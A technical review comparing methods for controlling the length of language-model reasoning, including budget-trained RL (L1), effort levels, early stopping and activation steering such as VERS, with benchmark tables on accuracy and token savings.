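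Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with budget forcing on the original DeepScaleR. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher, more than doubling the accuracy of budget forcing. Part of the reason is that a forced stop can interrupt the model halfway through a calculation, while L1 fits its reasoning to the budget. But L1 had also been trained for hundreds of additional steps on short responses, unlike the original DeepScaleR. Aggarwal and Welleck also trained a version of DeepScaleR with a 4,000-token limit and no stated budgets. Applying budget forcing to that version would have separated the benefit of following a budget from the benefit of training on short responses.

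They used this 4,000-token version to measure what the budgets cost in accuracy. L1-Exact scored about 1 point lower on average, and L1-Max about the same. The loss was concentrated on AIME:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original DeepScaleR | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| 4,000-token version | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |

L1-Exact scored 15.4 points lower than the original model on AIME 2024, and the version without budgets lost about half as much. Aggarwal and Welleck expect training with longer responses to close the gap, but they did not test this.

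L1 did better with small budgets than its size would suggest. On four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max averaged 47.8% accuracy with 816 tokens, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o averaged 45.6% with 840. L1-Exact scored 42.2% at a similar length. Reasoning models can therefore give useful short answers after this training, but the result covers only mathematics, which was also the subject of the training questions.

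The model also used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. One problem asked for the largest possible real part of an expression in complex numbers. With 512 tokens, L1-Exact reached the last step, added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600 instead of 291,600, and gave the wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it did the sum correctly and answered 540. One pair of responses isn't enough to establish that the larger budget prevented the error, but it fits the pattern in the word counts.

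### How closely the model follows the budget

On mathematics, L1-Exact's average response length over a whole benchmark was within about 3% of the requested length. Responses that are too long and too short cancel out in this average. The root-mean-square (RMS) error prevents this by squaring each miss before averaging. The table gives both errors for L1-Exact and for the same model after 500 more training steps.

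| Tasks | Mean error | RMS error | Mean error, longer training | RMS error, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.01% | 18.44% | 3.15% | 10.04% |
| General reasoning (GPQA, LSAT) | 21.22% | 31.37% | 10.89% | 16.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 40.54% | 42.61% | 23.57% | 33.48% |

For a user who asks for 2,048 tokens, an 18% miss is about 380 tokens. L1-Exact therefore controls average length precisely over many mathematics questions, but only roughly on any one of them. The longer training nearly halved the error on individual questions but slightly lowered accuracy at large budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this drop to the model having less freedom to write long chains for hard problems.

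The errors on other tasks are much larger, although accuracy on GPQA and on law-school admission questions still rose with the budget. On MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, the mean error is almost as large as the RMS error, which suggests that most responses missed the budget in the same direction. They were probably too short, because the largest misses came at the largest budgets and factual questions need little reasoning.

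L1's precision on mathematics is a notable improvement over the results of Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that their model couldn't follow a token limit even with training. The training signal is a plausible reason, though the models also differ. LCPO scores the model's own responses by their distance from the requested length, so the model gets direct feedback whenever it misses. An operator who needs a guaranteed ceiling can still add a forced stop, which should interrupt fewer responses if the model usually finishes near its budget.

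### Budgets and effort levels in released models

The Korean company NAVER used both L1 rewards to train a large commercial model, described in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompt, with N set to 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. They expected the model to learn to keep to a budget faster with these few values than with L1's continuous range. They trained it for about 300 steps with the exact reward, then for about 100 steps with the maximum reward to shorten the reasoning where possible.

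This shows that a developer found the method practical in a full training pipeline and with budgets four times as large as L1's, but not how well the model keeps to those budgets. The main evaluation measures accuracy, mostly on Korean-language benchmarks, and limits every chain of thought to 4,096 tokens, so it can't test the two largest budgets.

DeepSeek's 2026 model has an effort level instead of a token budget. As *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains, the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's message, states a number from 1 to 100, and higher numbers ask for more thorough reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the developers sampled several responses to each question at several effort levels. They subtracted a length penalty from each response's reward:

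penalty = min(C_max, k(b) × L / L_norm)

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / τ)

Here L is the number of reasoning tokens, L_norm a reference length, b the effort level, b_min the lowest level used in training and C_max the largest possible penalty. The penalty per token, k(b), falls as effort rises. If τ were 25, for example, raising the effort from 50 to 75 would cut the penalty per token by 63%, and raising it to 100 would cut it by 86%. Training compares responses only with others at the same effort level.

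The developers subtract the average reward within each of these groups but do not divide by the standard deviation. When every response to an easy question is correct and below the maximum penalty, the rewards differ only because of response length. Dividing would then cancel k(b), leaving the same pressure to be brief at every effort level.

The report also derives why the price should fall exponentially. A model that maximizes its reward should keep reasoning until the next token's benefit equals its price. Suppose the benefit, measured as the increase in the chance of solving the problem, decays in proportion to exp(−L / s), where s is large for problems that reward long thought. Setting the benefit equal to the price and taking logarithms gives

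preferred length = constant + (s / τ) × b

Each additional point of effort therefore adds the same number of tokens to a given problem, and that number is larger for problems with a larger s. With τ at 25, one point adds 200 tokens if s is 5,000 and 800 tokens if s is 20,000. The developers present this as a local approximation, not a prediction of exact lengths. It still explains why an effort level can't be read as a token budget, since the level sets the penalty on reasoning and the number of tokens used also depends on the problem.

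At effort 25, the model averaged 4,600 tokens on AIME 2026 and 29,100 on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems. At effort 100, it averaged 11,400 and 86,100. Average accuracy over eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% at effort 25 to 76.3% at effort 100. More than half of that gain came from Apex, where accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%, while accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose only 1.3 points.

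DeepSeek's public service offers three settings, low, high and max, which correspond to effort levels of 50, 75 and 100. Levels between 60 and 80 gave most of the highest level's accuracy with less than half its tokens. On programming tasks where the model worked as an agent, using tools over many turns, the final step to 100 made the work 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. In the developers' tests of three agent programs, length always rose with effort, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or dipped at intermediate levels.

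Effort settings with similar names may work differently, and many developers don't explain theirs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks for agents. Models often solved more tasks at higher effort but failed some they had solved at lower effort. A few such reversals are expected because a model run twice at the same setting won't solve exactly the same tasks. The evidence on cost is stronger. On simple tasks that were solved at every level, higher effort cost much more, and turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money because the agents took more turns and reprocessed a growing text each time. The study recommends that providers state what each level controls, including its token budget.

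### Budgets compared with steering strengths

A trained budget, an effort level and a steering strength are all numbers that an operator can change between requests, but they control different things.

| Control | Unit | What it controls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced stop | Tokens | Hard maximum for each chain | Software that runs the model |
| L1-Exact | Tokens | Approximate length of each response | Prompt |
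| L1-Max | Tokens | Soft maximum for each response | Prompt |
| DeepSeek's effort level | 1 to 100 | Willingness to spend tokens | Prompt or service setting |
| Steering strength | None | Size of the shift in activations | Model's internals |

Steering strength isn't measured in tokens, and Lin and colleagues showed that its effect has to be measured for each model. Within the range where steering works, an operator could find the strength that gives an average of 2,000 tokens, but that average would hold only for one kind of question. An effort level has the same limitation.

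L1 doesn't need this calibration on mathematics, where a request for 2,000 tokens produces responses that average close to 2,000. On MMLU its mean error is 40%, so an operator would have to measure actual lengths there too. The steering experiments report average lengths, not how far individual responses fall from a target, so they can't be directly compared with L1 on precision. A new experiment could make that comparison by steering a model to the same average lengths as L1-Exact and comparing the RMS errors.

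The two methods differ more clearly in who can use them. Anyone who can prompt a model trained to follow a budget can set that budget, and two users of the same model can ask for different lengths at the same time. Steering requires control of the model while it runs, so customers of a closed commercial model can't use it unless the provider offers it. But an operator can change the steering strength partway through the reasoning, as Lin and colleagues' adaptive rule does, whereas L1 receives its budget before the reasoning starts.

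## Accuracy and token savings on the same models

A fair comparison of steering and length-penalized training would run both on the same model, with the same questions, prompt, sampling settings and token limit. Most papers instead compare a new method with others of its own kind. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill models are the best ones for comparing the two approaches, because researchers have tested both on them.

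### A test under one protocol

Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *The Halt Vector*. They computed a difference-of-means vector from R1-Distill 7B's states before and after it became confident of the right answer. Adding the vector at layer 18 shortened the reasoning by 31%, but accuracy on 64 problems fell from 72% to about 56%. They then trained the model's lower layers on 24 problems, without reinforcement learning, to reproduce the steered activations once the model had reasoned enough to answer correctly.

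They also trained the model with GRPO, using either the same length penalty for every problem or a separate token budget for each. The table gives the results on AMC problems, with eight samples per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens.

| Version of R1-Distill 7B | Accuracy | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.3% | 6,280 |
| GRPO with one penalty for all problems | 80.3% | 5,911 |
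| GRPO with the best per-problem budget | 83.0% | 5,996 |
| Steering vector trained into the weights | 82.2% | 4,760 |

The version with the trained-in vector saved 24% of the tokens, compared with 6% for the ordinary length penalty. The accuracies are too close to rank, since Jayabahu and Adeleke estimate the sampling error at about 4 points.

The length penalty was a weak baseline, however. It made the median response 8% longer and saved tokens only by shortening the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues found that LASER, a published length-penalty method, cut the same model's AMC responses by 53% with no loss of accuracy. Jayabahu and Adeleke say that a well-tuned length penalty is at least as efficient as their method. Their best result also comes from a trained model, while steering alone lost far more accuracy.

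### Trained models on five benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues compared their on-policy SFT with ten other methods on GSM8K, MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks for the training-free and reinforcement-learning methods.

| Method | Type | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
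| CoD | Prompt | 58.3% | 9,527 | 72.6% | 7,178 |
| DEER | Early stopping | 57.1% | 7,480 | 72.4% | 6,248 |
| O1-Pruner | Reinforcement learning | 57.2% | 4,787 | 72.8% | 7,162 |
| ER-RL | Reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 5,811 | 71.7% | 5,472 |
| ThinkPrune | Reinforcement learning | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| LASER | Reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 4,909 | 72.8% | 3,660 |
| L1 | Reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 2,268 | 67.3% | 2,356 |
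| On-policy SFT | Filtered self-training | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

For the 7B model, only the original model, on-policy SFT and L1 are on the accuracy-length frontier. LASER matches on-policy SFT's accuracy but uses about 1,200 more tokens. L1 uses slightly fewer tokens than on-policy SFT but is 5.5 points less accurate. For the 1.5B model, on-policy SFT uses the fewest tokens and is the most accurate.

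The averages depend heavily on AIME. The two AIME sets have only 60 problems in total, but they account for 69% of the original 7B model's average token count and about three quarters of L1's loss in accuracy. L1 saved 76% of the tokens on AIME 2024 but only 19% on GSM8K, where the original answers were already fairly short. An operator whose users mostly ask easy questions would therefore save a much smaller share of tokens than L1's average saving. L1 can also run at other token budgets, but its row shows results for only one.

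The two training-free methods, CoD and DEER, save much less than LASER or on-policy SFT, but neither edits activations. CoD, or Chain of Draft, is a prompt that asks for concise steps. DEER, which Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced, stops the reasoning when the model seems sure of its answer. Whenever the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software makes it give a trial answer. The confidence in that answer is the geometric mean of the highest probability at each token:

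confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If the trial answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, its confidence is 0.956. That is above DEER's threshold of 0.95, so the model stops reasoning and answers. Below the threshold, DEER discards the trial answer and lets the model continue reasoning. DEER doesn't change the residual stream, so the table shows that some trained models outperform a prompt and an early-stopping rule, but not how they compare with a steering vector or weight edit.

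### Skill and brevity

Reinforcement learning can make a model better at mathematics as well as shorten its reasoning. Steering also sometimes raises accuracy, but it has no comparable way to teach the model new mathematics. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which helps separate the improvement in mathematics from the shortening. The table gives results on AIME 2024.

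| Method | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% | 15,498 | 55.1% | 13,088 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 40.3% | 9,430 | 57.6% | 9,983 |
| AdaptThink | 30.9% | 7,917 | 55.2% | 10,393 |
| LC-R1 | 22.9% | 8,000 | 48.5% | 7,580 |
| LASER | 32.6% | 8,349 | 53.5% | 5,890 |
| DLER | 35.8% | 3,354 | 50.6% | 3,241 |
| DOT, 4K training limit | 43.1% | 3,342 | 54.8% | 2,958 |
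| DOT, 8K training limit | 52.2% | 5,151 | 62.6% | 4,903 |

In the ordinary reinforcement learning row, the 1.5B model is DeepScaleR, and the 7B model was trained on the DeepScaleR questions with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. This training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 2.5 points and saved 24% of its tokens, while DOT with the 8K limit raised accuracy by 7.5 points and saved 63%. Some of DOT's improvement over the original model may therefore come from ordinary training rather than length control.

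If a steering vector cut the original 7B model's responses to 4,903 tokens without changing its accuracy, it would shorten the reasoning as much as DOT did, but the steered model would score 7.5 points lower. To isolate the effect of length control, a researcher could train a model for correctness, steer it, and compare it with a model given the same training plus a length penalty. An operator choosing between finished models can compare their overall accuracy and response length, because higher accuracy is useful whatever caused it.

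The 7B comparison doesn't fully separate skill from brevity, because DAPO and DOT differ in more than how they treat length. The 1.5B experiments separate the two better. Nearly all of DOT's accuracy gain remained without its cutoff, and Li and colleagues also saw accuracy rise when they trained without SWAP's length penalty. But both recipes still capped response length, so the models were still under some pressure to be brief.

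On-policy SFT has much less of this confound. Zhao and colleagues also measured Pass@N, the share of questions for which at least one of several samples is correct. After training, it rose from 73.5% to 73.6% for the 1.5B model and from 84.6% to 85.7% for the 7B model. Average accuracy hardly changed either. The training therefore seems to have shortened the answers without adding much mathematical skill, so on-policy SFT is a better benchmark for steering than DOT is.

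*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) separates skill from the style of reasoning more directly. It tests an 8-billion-parameter model in its non-thinking mode, with an added vector that pushes it towards its thinking mode. At a strength of 0.5, the steered model wrote 12.4 reflection words per response on AIME, about as many as a version trained with reinforcement learning, but it scored only 29%, compared with 43% for the trained version.

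This suggests that training changed more than how often the model stopped to reflect. However, the compared responses differed in length, and there was only one sample per problem. At a strength of 1, the steered model scored 60%, although 24% of its responses reached the 32,000-token limit. So the original model could solve many more problems without new training when it thought for longer. Some of a trained model's apparent skill may come from more efficient use of abilities it already had.

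### Activation edits among the training-free baselines

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues compare DOT with seven training-free methods on the 7B model. Six of them leave the activations alone:

- TCC states a token count in the prompt.
- CoD asks for concise steps.
- NoThinking makes the model skip its reasoning.
- Dynasor-CoT asks for an answer at regular intervals and stops after three in a row agree.
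- DEER and its variant DEER-Pro stop when the model is confident.

The only activation edit is SEAL, the steering method that acts at the breaks between steps. The appendix reports a result for SEAL on MATH-500 but not on AIME. Training looks clearly better on MATH-500, where DOT with the 8K limit scored 94.3% with 1,293 tokens and SEAL scored 89.4% with 2,661.

This comparison may not have used the unified protocol that Wu and colleagues describe. The results for five of the seven methods, including SEAL, match those of Yang and colleagues to the last digit. Yang and colleagues measured 41.7% on AIME 2024 for the original 7B model, while Wu and colleagues measured 55.1% for the same model. Much of the apparent gap between DOT and the training-free methods therefore comes from the difference between these baselines.

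Measured against their own baselines, SEAL raised MATH-500 accuracy by 2 points and saved 31% of the tokens, while DOT raised it by 2.1 points and saved 68%. On AIME 2024, DEER and DOT each gained 7.5 points, but DEER saved 29% of the tokens and DOT saved 63%. DOT's percentage savings are still about twice those of SEAL and DEER, but most of its accuracy advantage disappears.

Comparing each method with its own baseline doesn't remove every difference in protocol. DEER's effect on the 7B model's AIME 2024 accuracy was +7.5 points for Yang and colleagues, −1.4 for Zhao and colleagues and −6.7 for Jayabahu and Adeleke, who always picked the most likely next token instead of sampling. A low baseline may have helped DEER in Yang and colleagues' test. Their original model scored 23.7% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly worse than guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. DEER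 can get a usable answer in such cases by stopping the response early.

LASER's results are more consistent. On AIME 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that LASER lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 2.7 points and its token use by 56%, while Wu and colleagues found drops of 1.6 points and 55%.

### Results from separate papers

The next table gives results for R1-Distill 7B on MATH-500, each compared with the original model's result in the same paper. The results for L1, LASER and on-policy SFT come from tests by Zhao and colleagues, and those for DLER and DOT come from tests by Wu and colleagues.

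| Method | Type | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, strength 4 | Steering | 92.9% | −1.5 points | 18% |
| SEAL | Steering | 87.4% | +2.0 points | 31% |
| Manifold Steering | Steering | 88.2% | +0.2 points | 41% |
| Lin and colleagues, strength 16 | Steering | 92.9% | −11.8 points | 59% |
| The Halt Vector | Steering trained into weights | 93.4% | −0.4 points | 20% |
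| LASER | Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | −1.0 points | 55% |
| L1 | Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | −1.6 points | 59% |
| DLER | Reinforcement learning | 92.2% | +0.2 points | 64% |
| DOT, 8K limit | Reinforcement learning | 92.2% | +2.1 points | 68% |
| On-policy SFT | Filtered self-training | 93.0% | −1.6 points | 71% |

The original accuracies range from 87.4% to 93.4%, so small differences between methods mean little. The spread is wider on AIME 2024, where seven papers measured the same unmodified model at 41.7%, 50.0%, 50.4%, 51.2%, 52.5%, 54.0% and 55.1%.

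Token limits can account for part of this, because tighter limits favour methods that shorten responses. The Halt Vector tests stopped responses at 16,000 tokens, which left 31% to 38% of the original model's AIME attempts unfinished, compared with 6% to 9% after training. The Manifold Steering tests used a similar limit, while Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. Zhao and colleagues must have allowed at least 28,148, because one method in their tests averaged that many on AIME 2025.

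Sampling and prompts also differ. Wu and colleagues drew 32 samples per problem at temperature 0.6, Jayabahu and Adeleke drew at least four, and Yang and colleagues drew four on the smaller benchmarks. Wu and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, while L1's prompt normally includes a token budget. The Halt Vector figures also leave out the tokens in the final answer.

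Even so, the difference in token savings is probably too large for these settings to explain. Steering saved up to 41% of tokens on MATH-500 without a clear loss of accuracy, while the trained models saved 55% to 71% and lost at most 1.6 points. The closest match is between L1 and Lin and colleagues' vector at strength 16. Both started at nearly the same accuracy and saved 59%, but L1 lost 1.6 points and the steered model lost 11.8. A better steering method might lose less accuracy at that length, although Manifold Steering also lost accuracy at higher strengths.

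The gap in token savings is wider on harder problems. On AIME 2024, Manifold Steering's saving fell to 22%, while LASER saved 55% or 56% and on-policy SFT saved 67%, each with a small loss of accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on the data behind a steering vector

Another way to compare steering with training is to give both the same data, as Sun and colleagues did in their Steer2Edit experiments on Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B. They fine-tuned each model to imitate the short responses used to build the steering vector, once by updating every weight and once with a rank-one LoRA adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains a very small addition to each matrix.

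Full fine-tuning shortened the reasoning, but it was only about as accurate as steering at any given length. The adapter had little effect. Sun and colleagues conclude that Steer2Edit gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and length than either kind of fine-tuning, though they report these results only in plots.

This is a reasonable test of what a small set of short answers can teach a model, but it provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. Imitation training raises the probability of every token in a fixed set of answers and gives no feedback on whether the model's own answers are correct or too long. The training answers also came from GSM8K, so they included no examples of how much reasoning a hard competition problem needs.

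Zhao and colleagues' results show how much this difference matters. Their own method did worse on fixed batches of answers. They also included three methods that fine-tune on prepared data. On the 7B model, these three methods produced average token counts from 1% below the original to 57% above it, and they lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 27.3 points.

Jayabahu and Adeleke offer one explanation. In their training data, the tokens where the model stops reasoning and commits to an answer made up about 0.34% of the loss, so ordinary fine-tuning put almost no weight on the decision to stop and left length unchanged. When they gave those tokens more weight, responses got shorter, but accuracy fell by roughly one percentage point for each percentage point of tokens saved. A length penalty applies to the whole response, so it doesn't depend on those tokens' small share of the loss.

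### Larger and more capable models

Nearly all of these results come from small models solving mathematics problems. The 1.5B model has the most room to improve, which may exaggerate the advantage of training. When Wu and colleagues tested DOT on two stronger models, its accuracy gain on AIME 2024 almost disappeared.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with DOT | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|
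| R1-Distill 1.5B, 8K limit | 30.0% | 52.2% | 67% |
| R1-Distill 7B, 8K limit | 55.1% | 62.6% | 63% |
| R1-Distill 32B, 8K limit | 72.4% | 73.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3-4B, 16K limit | 73.4% | 73.2% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B, 32K limit | 73.4% | 74.1% | 20% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the strongest reasoning models have already been trained so much that they can learn little more from public question sets. If so, a comparison on such models would depend mainly on how well each method shortens reasoning, and differences in skill would confound it less.

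Even then, training may still do better. On AIME 2024, Lin and colleagues' vector at strength 16 saved 13% of Qwen3-8B's tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. DOT with the 16K limit saved 38% on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The two models started with similar accuracies and output lengths but differ in size, so testing both methods on one of them would be more informative.

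## Hard problems and the reasoning that should be kept

A chain of thought may contain a dozen checks, where one catches a mistake and the rest confirm steps that were already right. Good length control would keep the useful check and drop the others. Average accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a method does this, because a model can lose important checks on a few hard problems while its benchmark score barely changes.

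In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) measured how often checks matter in 1,000 responses by Qwen3-1.7B to MATH problems from levels 3 to 5. A check began at any paragraph whose first sentence contained a word of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But", and lasted at most four paragraphs. Vitenko forced the model to answer just before and just after each check.

| Forced answer before and after | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
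| Wrong, then right | 769 | 1.8% |
| Right, then the same | 18,026 | 41.4% |
| Wrong, then still wrong | 24,188 | 55.6% |
| Right, then wrong | 520 | 1.2% |

Only a tiny share of checks were useful, but each response contained about 44 checks, so there were roughly three useful ones for every four responses. Some of these probably reflect ordinary progress rather than the check itself, because an answer forced early in a solution is wrong when the model hasn't finished, and four more paragraphs may be enough to finish. The second row may also include useful checks, since a check that leaves a right answer unchanged may still have prevented a later error.

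*FoE* (2026) also finds that self-reflection corrects very few errors, and that it works better in a model's first solution than in later ones. When the researchers prompted Qwen3-8B about an early error during a later solution, refusals and what they call fake corrections were more common than real corrections. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues from similar evidence that models should check often where errors are likely and rarely where they are not. A method that does this has to identify where errors are likely.

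### A steering vector from edited explanations

Most steering vectors come from two contrasting sets of chains. VERS builds one from a single chain by editing text descriptions of its activations. It uses a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description. Vitenko trained a pair for layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, then built the vector in five steps:

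1. Take one correct solution to an AIME 2025 problem and record the activation at 35 paragraph breaks, each just before the model began to doubt its work.
2. Have the first model describe each activation. The last paragraph of a description predicts the text to come, for example "Or perhaps I made a miscalculation?"
3. Replace that last paragraph with a fixed one predicting that the derivation will continue.
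4. Have the second model turn both descriptions into activations, and subtract the original from the edited version.
5. Scale the 35 differences to unit length, average them and scale the result to unit length again.

The result is one fixed direction, N. While the model reasons, VERS adds N to the state h at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α|h|N

Here |h| is the length of the state, so at a strength of 1 the added vector is as long as the state. The rule does not depend on whether a check is about to start or would be useful.

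A single edit has roughly the effect its text describes. At breaks just before "Wait", the unsteered model went on to express doubt 96.5% of the time. Adding that break's own edit once, at a strength of 0.25, lowered the rate to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%. At ordinary breaks, an edit that predicted doubt raised the rate from 8.8% to 35.1%.

It is less certain that the descriptions themselves matter. The autoencoder recovers 63% of the variance in activations on web and chat text but only 30% on reasoning chains, and its descriptions sometimes quote sentences that aren't in the chain. Vitenko did not test whether handwritten text that doesn't describe a real activation would give the same direction. Vectors built from other chains were nearly identical to N (cosine similarity of at least 0.93), but rewording the fixed paragraph lowered the average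 similarity to 0.75. The inserted sentence may therefore affect the direction more than the chain does.

### Small losses on easy questions, larger ones on hard questions

On the full GSM8K test, VERS cut Qwen3-1.7B's token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points from 90.3%. Without VERS, adding "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." to the instructions cut token use by 34.9% and lowered accuracy by only 0.09 points.

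VERS and the prompt were closest on the 997 questions that the model had solved every time in an earlier test. VERS saved 42.9% there and lost 0.78 points of accuracy, while the prompt saved 37.0% and lost 0.55 points. On the other 322 questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points and VERS left it about the same. An operator with mostly easy questions would gain little from using VERS instead of the one-line prompt.

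On MATH-500, VERS saved 31.3% of tokens and lost 3.05 points. The loss rose steadily with difficulty:

| MATH level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy (points) | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −8.2 |

The 134 level-5 problems account for almost three quarters of the total accuracy loss, and VERS also saved the smallest share of tokens on them, 24.8%. As a control, Vitenko added three random vectors of the same size at the same breaks. These made responses 5% to 8% longer and did not lower accuracy, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the token savings or the accuracy loss.

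Vitenko also compared VERS with other methods on the same model. SEAL, described earlier, steers at paragraph breaks with a vector built from contrasting kinds of paragraph, and DEER stops the reasoning once confidence in a trial answer is high. A word ban prevents the model from writing tokens such as "Wait" and "But", either at the breaks where VERS acts or everywhere. The table gives results on 400 MATH problems and 128 problems from the school math competitions AIME, AMC and HMMT.

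| Method | MATH accuracy change | MATH token saving | Competition accuracy change | Competition token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERS, strength 1 | −3.1 points | 32.2% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| VERS, strength 0.5 | −1.6 points | 29.8% | −5.6 points | 11.7% |
| Word ban at the same breaks | −2.6 points | 24.8% | −6.5 points | 12.6% |
| Word ban everywhere | −5.1 points | 30.5% | – | – |
| SEAL, default strength | −1.1 points | 16.4% | −4.3 points | 3.7% |
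| SEAL, tuned strength | −1.8 points | 18.6% | – | – |
| DEER | −2.9 points | 37.6% | −2.2 points | 7.6% |

On the MATH problems, half-strength VERS is better than tuned SEAL and the word ban at the same breaks. It saves more tokens than default-strength SEAL but fewer than DEER, and its accuracy loss is between theirs. On competition problems, every method scored lower than the original model, and only DEER's drop was small enough to be due to chance.

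The word bans also show that counting doubt words can be misleading. On a problem about the area of an ellipse, the ban at paragraph breaks removed every English expression of doubt, but the model kept checking in Chinese. On the same problem, VERS kept one geometric check that had no marker word.

On 387 development questions, mostly from GSM8K, Vitenko let the model think until four trial answers in a row agreed. Ending the reasoning there and having the model write its answer lowered accuracy by 3.9 points compared with letting it continue. Steering the rest of the reasoning with VERS cut the remaining thinking by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to +2.7). Reasoning after an answer has settled therefore corrects some mistakes, and a shorter version may keep much of that benefit on similar questions.

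#### Larger models

To use N in larger Qwen3 models, Vitenko fitted a linear map from the small model's activations to those of each larger model, and tuned the strength separately. The last two models have 30 and 235 billion parameters and use 3 and 22 billion of them per token.

| Model | Strength | MATH accuracy change | MATH token saving | Competition accuracy change | Competition token saving |
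|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | −2.1 points | 30.2% | −7.0 points | 14.1% |
| 8B | 0.75 | −0.1 points | 31.9% | −3.2 points | 11.1% |
| 30B-A3B | 0.75 | −0.6 points | 30.2% | −5.4 points | 11.6% |
| 235B-A22B | 1.50 | −0.8 points | 35.1% | −5.6 points | 22.5% |

Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened responses, so the maps alone don't produce the shorter responses. The small accuracy losses on MATH show little about harder problems, since the three larger models already solved at least 97.8% of the MATH problems. On competition problems, only the 8B model lost clearly less accuracy than the smallest model.

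Missing checks may not fully explain these losses. At full strength, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its competition responses. At a strength of 2, the largest model looped until it hit the token limit in 39% of responses. Halving the edit strength on the small model still left a loss of 5.6 points, but Vitenko's tests do not separate lost checks from other damage.

More checks did not help either. On 400 development questions, subtracting N at a strength of 0.25 nearly doubled the number of doubtful paragraphs and made responses 35% longer, with no clear change in accuracy. At a strength of 1, 55% of responses reached the token limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

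### Predicting which checks are useful

A vector that suppresses all checks could still be used selectively if something switched it off before the useful ones. Vitenko trained a probe to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a useful check was about to begin. Its AUC was 0.84, which means that given one break that comes before a useful check and one that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher 84% of the time. So the activations contain information about which checks are useful.

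Two attempts to exploit the difference between useful and useless checks failed. One built a new direction only from breaks before checks that had left a right answer unchanged. This direction was almost identical to one built from useful checks (cosine similarity of at least 0.98), possibly because the inserted sentence is the same before both kinds of check. On hard MATH problems, the new direction saved 30.2% of tokens and lost 3.7 points, while N saved 29.5% and lost 3.3 points.

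The other attempt kept N, but when the probe's score at a break was high, VERS skipped that break and the next three. The control skipped the same share of breaks at random. The probe version scored 86.75% and saved 20.1% of tokens, while the random version scored 87.75% and saved 29.5%.

An AUC of 0.84 is of little use when the target is this rare. Of 10,000 paragraph breaks, about 51 come before a useful check. Vitenko set the gate to fire at the highest-scoring 10%, or 1,000 breaks, and on unsteered responses it caught 36.6% of the useful ones, or about 19. That is nearly four times better than chance, but about 98% of the firings would still be false alarms. The effect on checks per response was as follows:

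| Version | Useful checks | Useless checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.74 | 21.1 |
| VERS at every eligible break | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| VERS with random skipping | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| VERS with the gate | 0.48 | 7.6 |

The gate kept twice as many useful checks as random skipping, but accuracy did not rise. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is −2.7 to +0.6 points, so the test could have missed a small benefit. A change in the forced answer may also be a poor measure of which checks the final answer depends on. Plain VERS, which has no gate, removed 84% of useful checks and 94% of useless ones, so it was already slightly selective, although the 84% is based on only 23 useful checks.

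Other steering work is more promising but has tested less demanding cases. *Reflection Steering* (2026) proposes that ordinary steering vectors mix reflection with useful reasoning, and tries to separate the two before removing the reflection. It cut reasoning tokens by 16.9% on average across six combinations of model and benchmark while largely preserving accuracy. That reduction is about half of what VERS achieved on MATH. Because a weaker edit also does less harm, only a comparison at equal reasoning length would show whether the separation helped.

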